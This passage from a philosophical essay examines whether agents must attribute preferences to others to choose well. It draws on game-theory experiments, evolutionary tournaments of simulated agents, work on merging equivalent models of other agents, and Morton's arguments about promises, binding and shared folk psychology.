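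The researchers considered replacing the second movers with a computer program, which would have made no mistakes. But they would have had to tell the first movers that the program always chose the option that paid it most, and that was a large part of what they wanted the first movers to work out for themselves. About 90 per cent of the time, the human second movers chose the option that paid them more, so their choices were a fairly good guide to their payoffs.

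In pilot sessions many first movers did quite well with a rule of thumb, which was to pick the side with the higher average payoff. The researchers therefore left out games in which the first mover had a dominant act from round 16, and games in which the rule gave the right answer from round 31. In the last 60 rounds first movers chose the best act 69 per cent of the time when the rule gave no answer, and 48 per cent of the time when it gave the wrong one. Tossing a coin would have been right half the time in both cases, so first movers were still drawn to the rule, though their choices improved over the rounds.

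To find out what the first movers were learning, Kimbrough and colleagues looked at what each of them had already seen when she faced a game. If she had played the game before, even a naive player could do better at it. If the game was new to her, she might have seen her partners choose between the relevant pairs, or she might need transitivity to work out the answer. The students also filled in the Autism-Spectrum Quotient, a questionnaire on which people with more autistic traits score higher. The table gives the number of percentage points that each kind of experience added to a first mover's chance of choosing the best act, for everyone and for three scores on the questionnaire:

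| First mover's experience | Everyone | Score of 13.5 | Score of 20 | Score of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had played the same game | 5 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| New game, had seen the relevant choices | 9 | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| New game, needed transitivity | 4.5 | 13 | 3 | −6 |

The nine points are good evidence that people apply what they have learned about others' choices to new games. They also show how far people fall short of the model's players, who would always choose correctly in these cases. The figure for transitivity is much less certain, with a standard error of 3.4 points.

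These effects appear only when one counts the choices of a first mover's own partners. After each round, the screen also showed what all the other second movers had done. This was just as informative, because all second movers had the same payoffs, but there was no clear sign that first movers learned from it.

Kimbrough and colleagues take the questionnaire results as evidence that their experiment measured part of what psychologists call theory of mind. Questionnaire scores made no difference in games with a dominant act, but they made a significant difference to how well people used transitivity. However, they made a similar difference to how well people learned from games they had already played, which doesn't require thinking about the partner, and no significant difference to the nine-point effect, the main evidence that people learned preferences. Something more general than theory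 of mind, such as how closely people followed earlier rounds, might explain this pattern better.

The logical problem also applies to the nine-point effect. A first mover might notice that her partner chose an outcome worth 2 to her over one worth 5. She could then expect the same choice in every game that contained those two outcomes, without considering what he gained from it. The experiment therefore shows that people carry information about others' choices from one game to another, but not that they attribute preferences.

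### A tournament with changing games

A cannot use a list of pairs or a ranking to predict how B will choose when the outcomes are new. Qi and Vul (2020), in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, make this criticism of Robalino and Robson, whose players have to learn where each new outcome belongs in the ranking. In Qi and Vul's own simulations, every agent can see both players' payoffs, so the only preference it has to learn is how much its opponent cares about the other player.

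A number, λ, represents how much an agent cares about the other player's payoff. The agent's utility is its own payoff plus λ times the other player's, so λ is 1 for an altruist, 0 for a selfish agent and −1 for a spiteful one. Once an agent has estimated its opponent's λ, it can predict what the opponent will do in games that neither has played.

Seven agents took part in the tournament. One played tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last act. Three agents, one for each value of λ, had no model of the opponent and always assumed it was equally likely to choose either act. The other three, also one for each value, assumed that the opponent had no model of them and estimated its λ from its choices. Each pairing lasted 100 rounds, with new payoffs in every round, and Qi and Vul repeated the simulation 20 times. They then used the average scores to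 simulate evolution in a population that began with equal numbers of all seven agents.

When every game was a Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat took over the population. A selfish agent gains nothing from predicting its opponent in this game, because it defects whatever the opponent does. When any symmetric game could come up, tit-for-tat died out, and the population settled at about 70 per cent selfish agents without a model and 30 per cent with one. When any game with two acts per player could come up, selfish agents with a model took over. Tit-for-tat did no better than an agent choosing at random, since copying an opponent's last act makes little sense when the same act has different payoffs in the next round.

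The agents also estimated each other's λ much better when they played a wider range of games. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with any negative λ always defects, so its opponent can tell that it is spiteful but not how spiteful. Morton had a similar reason for requiring a rich enough variety of situations.

A tournament between seven agents is too little evidence for the word "requires" in Qi and Vul's title. The goal-based agents are also crude. Those without a model learn nothing in 100 rounds against the same opponent, and those with one learn a single number and wrongly assume that all their opponents expect random play. The tournament did not include an agent that always assumes its opponent will choose whichever act has the higher average payoff for itself. Such an agent could predict a selfish opponent that has no model at least as well as the winner did, without inferring anything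 about it.

### When both players predict each other

Agents without a model did well in symmetric games partly because a prediction can be worse than none if the opponent is predicting too. Suppose two people each want a place to themselves. An empty café is worth 3 to each of them, an empty library is worth 2, and sharing either place is worth nothing. An agent that expects random play goes to the café, which is worth 1.5 to it on average, against 1 for the library. An agent that predicts this goes to the library. The table shows what the agent on the left gets against each opponent:

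| | Opponent expects random play | Opponent predicts |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent expects random play** | 0 | 3 |
| **Agent predicts** | 2 | 0 |

Two predictors each expect the other to be at the café, so both go to the library. Each kind of agent does better when it is rare, so evolution would lead to a mixture of the two. In this game, the mixture would have three agents that expect random play for every two predictors.

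Mohlin (2009), in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, finds similar mixtures among players who reason to different depths. Type 0, the usual level-0 player, chooses at random, and each higher type responds to all the lower types in their true relative proportions, rather than just the one below. In coordination games all types above 0 make the same choice, so deeper reasoning gains nothing. In games like the one with the café and the library, different types coexist. In some games solvable by iterated dominance, the deepest reasoners take over, but not always if they can recognise opponents who reason less deeply. Mohlin leaves out the effort that deeper reasoning takes, which would give the lower types a further advantage. He notes that in experiments most people seem to reason one or two steps ahead, and very few go further.

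In Dale Stahl's 1993 model, players face the same game repeatedly, and smarter players cannot drive out those who don't reason at all but happen to have the right strategy. Robalino and Robson reply that this luck does not last when the games keep changing. Any rule based only on a player's own payoffs will be wrong in some fraction of new games, and a player who has learned the others' preferences will eventually beat it.

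Their games also avoid the two predictors' problem, because B chooses a plan after A has chosen the envelope and so can predict him from his preferences alone. When two players choose at the same time, each may also need to know what the other expects. Both predictors in the example are right about what the other wants, but each gets 0 because they are wrong about what the other expects. An agent that expected random play would have got 3 against the same opponent.

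### Doing the same things more cheaply

Attributing preferences could also be worthwhile if it led to the same choices with less effort. Philosophers have developed this kind of argument mainly to explain why organisms have beliefs and desires of their own.

Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kim Sterelny hold that beliefs and desires evolved because they make behaviour flexible in a way that reflexes do not. In *The adaptive importance of cognitive efficiency* (2010), Armin Schulz replies that an organism driven by reflexes can be just as flexible, but that beliefs and desires let organisms do the same things with much less cognitive work. According to a review of his later book, *Efficient Cognition*, he argues that an animal needs a shorter table of responses and fewer connections if it combines the various signs of a predator in one representation. Whiten's intervening variable reduces the number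 of links in the same way.

Representations also take time and resources. Schulz accepts in *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making* that using them tends to be slower than relying on reflexes. The review objects that a shorter table does not by itself make an animal more efficient, because the animal also needs resources to store, retrieve and manipulate its representations.

Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, makes a similar case for preferences. He uses the word to mean states inside an animal that represent the value of its available acts, not just a pattern in its behaviour. An animal that goes to drink may risk meeting a predator and miss a chance to eat, and how much each of these matters changes as it gets thirstier or hungrier. If it values all its acts on a common scale, it can compare acts with quite different advantages and disadvantages.

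Animals can sometimes manage with something simpler than preferences. Sea slugs eat almost anything, but while laying eggs they release a hormone that suppresses eating, so they avoid eating the eggs without representing them as bad to eat. However, an animal with a fixed order of priorities cannot make trade-offs. If safety always came before food, it would give up any amount of food to avoid the slightest risk. Spurrett concludes that preferences can make choices more efficient, but declines to claim that efficient choice is impossible without them.

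The argument for a common scale applies only partly to attribution. An animal has to compare all its needs to decide which to act on, but A does not have to decide for B. She only needs to know which option he will take, and only when this affects what she should do. She also has less evidence of B's needs than of her own. She has to infer his thirst from his circumstances and behaviour, whereas her body signals her own, although Spurrett points out that even internal signals can be ambiguous. Attributing a preference may therefore take more effort than having one and be useful less often.

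Spurrett adds in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* that preferences could have evolved before anything like beliefs. He appeals to model-free reinforcement learning, in which a program compares the predicted reward of an act with the actual reward and adjusts its future choices. Such a program can learn to choose well without representing how its environment works. This part of his argument does not apply to attributing preferences. If A attributes a preference to B, she represents a fact about the world, so she must already have something like a belief.

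People seem to avoid this effort when they can. Nasvytis et al. found that participants ignored other agents' beliefs when they could predict behaviour without them. Participants took beliefs into account only after training on a task that required it.

### Why an oracle removes the advantage

Attributing preferences helps Robalino and Robson's players because they cannot learn every game before they meet it. A player who already knew the best act in each game would not need to attribute preferences, and the model allows for such a player. Each of A's payoffs belongs to only one outcome, so her own payoffs are enough to identify the game. Some rule that links those payoffs directly to acts must therefore give the best act in every game that will ever come up. A player born with this rule would be naive by Robalino and Robson's definition, but she would never do worse than the sophisticated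 players, and she would do better if sophistication reduced their payoffs.

Robalino and Robson allow only a finite number of naive strategies, and point out that nobody could choose this rule in advance without knowing what would happen. The restriction is reasonable in a model of evolution, but Morton's oracle gives A that kind of knowledge. So new situations do not make attributing preferences necessary for an agent that always chooses well.

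New situations can make information about others' preferences necessary in a more limited sense, for agents that have to learn which acts are best. If new games come too quickly for such an agent to learn each one, but slowly enough for others to reveal their preferences, it needs a way to use the choices it has seen others make in games it has never played. A list of those choices may be enough, but a ranking is better when there are many outcomes. In either case, the agent needs information about what others prefer but, like a player with a coupled learning rule, doesn't need the concept of a preference.

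## How much about others has to be represented

On most afternoons, A can choose well while knowing much less about B than how he ranks every outcome. Similarly, a waiter may need to know how long the cook will take over a dish, but not how the cook makes it. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) gives this example and proves that, in a very broad class of situations, an agent can work out an exact best response from a summary of how the others affect its own part of the problem. But constructing the summary requires starting from the others' policies, so the theorem shows how little information an agent needs to keep, not how it could get that information.

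One can also start with an agent's hypotheses about another agent's mind and ask which of them the first agent can treat as equivalent without changing its own best action.

### Merging hypotheses that lead to the same acts

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) developed a framework for agents that model each other. A model of another agent covers what that agent wants, believes and can do, and may include that agent's own model of the first agent. They found that an agent with rich models of others does at least as well as one with simpler models, and usually better.

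The number of models an agent needs of another agent can grow quickly. In a standard test problem, two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and gold behind the other. At each step an agent can open either door or listen. It may hear a growl from the left or the right, and a creak from the left, the right or neither, depending on whether the other agent opened a door. These combine into six possible observations, all of them unreliable. If the first agent starts with one model of the second, and the model always yields a single action, the first agent may need six models after one step and 7,776 after five.

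*Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Zeng and Doshi, 2014) reduces the number of models by using behavioural equivalence, which Doshi helped introduce in 2006. Two models are behaviourally equivalent if they give the other agent the same policy. The first agent keeps one model from each group of equivalent models and assigns it the whole group's probability. Zeng and Doshi prove that this never changes the first agent's solution, because a model of the other agent affects that solution only through the acts it predicts.

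In Zeng and Doshi's example, the second agent's degree of belief that the tiger is on the left may be 0.01, 0.05 or 0.5. It listens first in all three cases. After a growl from the right, it opens the left door if its initial belief was 0.01 or 0.05, but listens again if it was 0.5. The first agent can therefore treat 0.01 and 0.05 as the same, but has to keep 0.5 separate. If the first agent grouped its models of the second by their next act alone, it would put all three together. It would then never need more groups than there are acts, but its plan would generally be only approximately right, because models in the same group may lead to different acts at the next step.

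Merging equivalent models leaves the agent with fewer to keep track of, but to identify exactly which models are equivalent, it must first work out what the other agent would do under each one. Zeng and Doshi avoid some of this work by solving only a few models and assuming that an agent with nearly the same beliefs would act the same way.

### A bully and his possible teachers

An agent can merge still more hypotheses if it considers its own preferences. Pynadath and Marsella (2007), in *Minimal Mental Models*, simulated a classroom with a bully, his victim, an onlooker who may laugh along, and a teacher who can scold or punish. The teacher weighs the interests of the three students. If the weights are multiples of 0.1 and add up to 1, there are 66 possible teachers. Each has seven possible responses to each of the four combinations of actions by the bully and the onlooker, so she can choose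 among 7⁴ = 2,401 policies.

Pynadath and Marsella also worked out which teachers each of 66 possible bullies, all with different preferences, had to tell apart. When they merged teachers who would treat a bully the same way, 58 of the bullies had to distinguish only five kinds of teacher, and the other eight only four. In all 4,356 pairings of a bully and a teacher, the teachers used just eight of their policies. Most of the other policies, such as punishing the bully only when he behaved well, would make no sense for any of the teachers.

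A bully can also ignore a difference between two teachers' policies if confusing them would not lower his expected payoff. A bully who cares only about hurting his victim does not mind whether the teacher punishes him, but he needs to know whether she would punish the onlooker, because he wants the onlooker to laugh. Pynadath and Marsella call this test utility equivalence. When they added it, every bully needed to distinguish between two and four kinds of teacher. Seven of the bullies could ignore what kind of teacher they had if they accepted a loss of up to 10 per cent of their expected payoff.

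### How merged hypotheses separate again

A can apply both tests to B. Let the library have a reading room and a talking room again, as in Domcord II. Meeting B is worth 3 to A at the café and 2 in either room, and missing him is worth nothing. She has four hypotheses about him:

| What B wants | A's degree of belief | Where he goes today | If the library had no fines | If he had heard A would be at the café |
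|---|---|---|---|---|
| To return a book and avoid a fine | 0.3 | reading room | café | reading room |
| To revise for an exam | 0.2 | reading room | reading room | reading room |
| A's company, which he expects at the library | 0.2 | talking room | talking room | café |
| Coffee | 0.3 | café | café | café |

Today the book and the exam lead B to the same room, so A can merge those two hypotheses. If he wants her company, he will be in the other room, but she should still go to the library, so she can merge all three and give them a total probability of 0.7. The library is then worth 1.4 to her and the café 0.9, the same as if she had kept the hypotheses separate. To choose well today, she needs only a probability that he will be at the library.

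Adding the talking room to the merger is safe because A likes both rooms equally. Suppose instead that finding B in the talking room were worth 5 to her, and that she gave the reading room a probability of 0.3, the talking room 0.2 and the café 0.5. She should still go to the library if she knew he was in the reading room or knew he was in the talking room, so the two rooms count as utility equivalent. The library is worth 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.6 to her and the café 1.5. But if she treated the talking room as the reading room, she would value the library at only 1 and go to the café. Pynadath and Marsella compare hypotheses two at a time, as if the agent were sure of one while the other was true, but an agent that is unsure also has to keep track of how much it stands to gain under each.

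A may have to distinguish the merged hypotheses in other situations. Without fines, B would go to the café if he had only wanted to return his book on time, but would still go to the reading room if he had an exam. If he had heard that A would be at the café, he would change his plans only if he wanted her company. For any two rows of the table, A's best act differs in at least one of the three situations, so she cannot merge any of the hypotheses if she has to choose well in all three and can find out which hypothesis is true.

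Zeng and Doshi compare their groups of models with the game-theoretic idea that two types of player are close if they behave similarly in all strategic situations. Morton's oracle also covers all strategic situations. An agent that considered all these situations would need every distinction between other agents that could affect its best act. It could still record these distinctions in a table of what each agent would do in each situation, without including what the agent wants.

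### An option that is better overlooked

An unnecessarily detailed picture of another agent usually does no harm beyond the effort it takes. But Morton describes a game in which both players do worse because one of them knows all his options:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 2, 2 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **a2** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **a3** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

B's dominant act is b1. A expects him to choose it, so she chooses a1, and each gets 2. Now suppose it never occurs to B that he could choose b1, and A knows this. Of his other acts, b2 is never worse than b3 and is better if A chooses a2, so he chooses b2. A's best response is a2, and each gets 3.

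A has to know that B has overlooked b1. If she thought he was considering it, she would choose a1, and he would get 0 from b2. So she does better here with a more accurate picture of B, and both do better if he overlooks b1.

Morton says it is sometimes best to pretend not to know that an option exists. But if B is only pretending, he can choose b1 once he is sure that A will choose a2. He then gets 4 and she gets 0, so A should choose a2 only if she is confident that he really has overlooked b1. An agent with an oracle can't overlook b1, because it is his best act whatever A does. If both players always choose their best acts and know this about each other, they get 2 each, which is less than either would get if B were a slightly worse chooser and A knew it.

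Ignoring some possibilities can also help people coordinate. Morton quotes the philosopher David Gauthier, who held that we often coordinate by thinking of a situation in a way that leaves only one best equilibrium. Two friends who like the café and the library equally could do this by thinking of the café as "our usual place" and the library as somewhere else.

### A shared psychology

This works only if both friends think of the café in that way. Morton generalises the point with the notion of a conventional psychology, a shared scheme for explaining actions that meets two conditions for each person in a group:

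- If most of the others use the scheme, it is in her interest to use it too.
- If she uses it, it serves her better the more of the others use it.

A scheme that met only the first condition would still be an equilibrium, but it must also meet the second to be a convention. Some people might wish the second condition didn't hold. For example, someone with a secret plan may prefer that others lack the concepts to work it out. Morton nevertheless assumes that social life will lead a group towards a psychology that meets both.

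Morton's example of two farmers suggests that people may need to represent more about each other than preferences and beliefs. Suppose a farmer gains 3 from being helped with his harvest and loses 1 by helping with the other's. If Tom and Dave help each other, each gains 2. But Dave's crop is ready a month before Tom's, and Dave is about to move away. Once Tom has helped him, Dave can keep his 3 by not helping in return, or end up with 2 by helping. Tom expects Dave not to help, so he doesn't help Dave, and neither gains anything.

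Gauthier, from whom Morton adapted the case, thought a rational Dave could escape this problem. He held that it can be rational to commit to an act that won't be the most advantageous one when the time comes, provided the agent expects to do better by making the commitment than by making none. Dave gains 2 if he makes a promise that Tom trusts and then keeps it, and 0 if he makes no promise, so by this standard it is rational for him to promise and then to help Tom.

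Morton's Tom would still lie awake wondering whether Dave will help, because Dave may agree that keeping his promise is rational and yet wonder whether an irrational act would turn out better for him. Dave might remember his aunt Florence, who set fire to the office of a man who had sold her a defective truck. She paid a large fine, but few people tried to cheat her afterwards. Unless a theory of rationality ties what is rational to what will generally turn out best for the agent, Tom cannot infer that Dave will help from the fact that helping would be rational.

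According to Morton, Tom needs information about how Dave's mind works. Perhaps Dave can do something now that makes it impossible for him not to help later, which Morton calls strong binding. This might work through remorse, if Dave would find letting Tom down unbearable, or through an intention that automatically takes priority over whatever Dave wants at the time.

With weak binding, people believe that promises bind, and someone who makes a promise will probably keep it. If q is the probability that Dave will keep his promise, helping is worth 3q − 1 to Tom, so he should help if q is above 1/3. Even if people trust promises more than they should, Dave's harvest will get in, and Tom's may too.

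If the farmers do not believe in binding at all, they have to arrange penalties. In Morton's example, Dave plants marijuana among Tom's crop, and they post an anonymous letter to the FBI that will take a month to arrive. Both will be in trouble unless Dave comes back to help harvest the crop and remove the marijuana. They could also join with others to set up courts that enforce contracts. Farmers of unlimited intelligence could devise a cheap remedy for almost every case, but Morton thinks people tend to rely either on costly institutions or on improvisation that often fails.

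Some kinds of binding can easily be described in terms of preferences and available acts. If remorse would lower Dave's payoff from breaking his promise by 2, he would get 1 by staying at home and 2 by helping, so helping would be his best act. If his promise made it impossible for him to stay at home, he would have one fewer act available. But if an old intention made him help when he could stay at home and would be better off doing so, he would not be choosing his best act, and Morton's reverse argument assumes that he does. Agents who satisfy that assumption can therefore bind themselves only by changing what they want or what they can do. A concept of binding is also useful to Tom because people, unlike these agents, may keep promises when it is not best for them.

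Morton believes that most cultures rely on people who cannot bind themselves completely but understand what doing so would mean. They describe one another as honourable or trustworthy, and being described this way can help make them so. The easiest way to seem trustworthy may be to become trustworthy. Someone who thinks of herself as trustworthy is also unlikely to make the plans she would need to betray anyone.

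A shared vocabulary can also make people cooperate by leaving out a distinction. Suppose two neighbours are building a barn. Each gets a benefit of 0, 2 or 4, depending on whether neither, one or both of them work. The effort of working subtracts 1 from a neighbour's benefit on a cool day and 3 on a hot day. Working is therefore the dominant act on a cool day, but on a hot day the neighbours are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each gets 1 if both work and 0 if both rest. If they think of both days simply as days for building the barn, they are likely to work on both.

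A neighbour who notices the difference can rest on the hot day and get 2 while the other works. Morton expects few such opportunities, partly because nobody is much cleverer than everyone around her. Someone whose thinking is too original will also lose the shared concepts she needs to anticipate what others will do.

### Cooperation or prediction

Many philosophers assume that everyday psychology is mainly for predicting what people will do. Daniel Dennett, for example, wrote that people constantly predict one another from their beliefs and desires, and that this nearly always works. In 1996, Morton accepted that people know a good deal about what others can and will do, but doubted that they base their own decisions largely on predictions of specific acts.

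In one of his examples, Wilma has arranged to meet the unreliable Dashiel at a restaurant. She thinks there is less than an even chance that he will be there, and can think of twelve other places where he might be just as likely to be. She goes to the restaurant anyway, because she has no better lead. Wilma decides without a definite prediction, but someone who chooses by forecasts could do the same, since the restaurant is her best choice if no other place is more likely.

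Morton also imagines a community whose members face one Prisoner's Dilemma after another. They judge from a person's demeanour which of two passing states she is in, say warm or cold, and cooperate only with people who seem warm. They also believe that warm people usually cooperate, which may be false, because a warm person defects against anyone who seems cold to her. With the payoffs from the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, two people who see each other as warm get 3 each, while two who see each other as cold get 1 each. So their psychology can serve them well even if its predictions are inaccurate, as long as others share it. But each would get more by defecting, so agents who always chose the best act on the causal view would not follow this rule.

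By the time he wrote *Folk psychology does not exist*, Morton doubted that everyday psychology was a single capacity. People deal with one another using several abilities that also have other uses. The ability to tell when someone is dangerous, for instance, also helps with alligators and landslides. People can catch another person's mood without attributing any state to her. Words such as "belief" and "desire" connect these abilities and make them look like one. Morton compares everyday psychology to a constellation, a pattern people notice in largely unrelated stars. He leaves open whether everyone combines the same abilities.

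One of these abilities is conditional thinking, which A also needs to question her oracle. Morton takes up Gregory Currie's suggestion that people learn to imagine others' decisions by adapting their ability to plan for situations they are not in. Someone who can work out what she would do if her kitchen caught fire can work out what another person would do by starting from that person's situation instead of her own. If this is right, agents who can think about variants already have part of what they need to think about each other.

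Morton also suggests in this paper that a creature with much greater cognitive powers than ours might have no beliefs. It would give every proposition a degree of belief and act on those degrees, without sorting propositions into those it accepts and those it doesn't. This counts against his earlier description of ideal choosers, who could attribute all-or-nothing beliefs to one another. People might find such attributions useful because they cannot keep track of anything finer.

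The review of Morton's 2002 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds his case for the role of cooperation persuasive overall, but objects to the theory of mind behind it. Morton treats beliefs as mental states and a person's reason for acting as the main cause of the act. The reviewer thinks his examples suggest a more interesting view, that understanding an act can mean knowing its aim, which is an intended effect of the act rather than a cause. When two people carry a table through a doorway, for example, each seems to anticipate the other's movements from what they are trying to achieve, without investigating what causes those movements.

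### What depends on the agents' make-up

Any agent that chooses well must act differently when its evidence about others calls for a different act. If A wants to be where B is, and can tell whether he is at the café or the library, then something about her must vary with his location, whether she thinks about his reasons, follows a behavioural rule or asks an oracle. This requirement limits which hypotheses about B she can merge, but she does not have to describe them in terms of his mind.

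Whether agents need a concept of binding, or words that others share, depends on what they are like. Morton says that we need a "psychological premise" before we can conclude what is rational for people like Dave and Tom to do. They should use strong binding if they can, but advising it doesn't help people who would fail.

How much an agent has to represent about others also depends on what it wants. Pynadath and Marsella point out that a teacher might prefer her students to like her rather than fear her, even if they would be completely obedient in either case. She then cannot merge the hypothesis that they like her with the hypothesis that they fear her. People often have preferences of this kind. In Morton's 1996 paper, Arthur wants to please Zenaida, who spends hours tying bassoon reeds, so he has a carpenter make her a special stand for it. He could have ordered the stand on an oracle's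 advice without thinking about her. But he wants her to be pleased, and he cannot represent that outcome without representing her state of mind.
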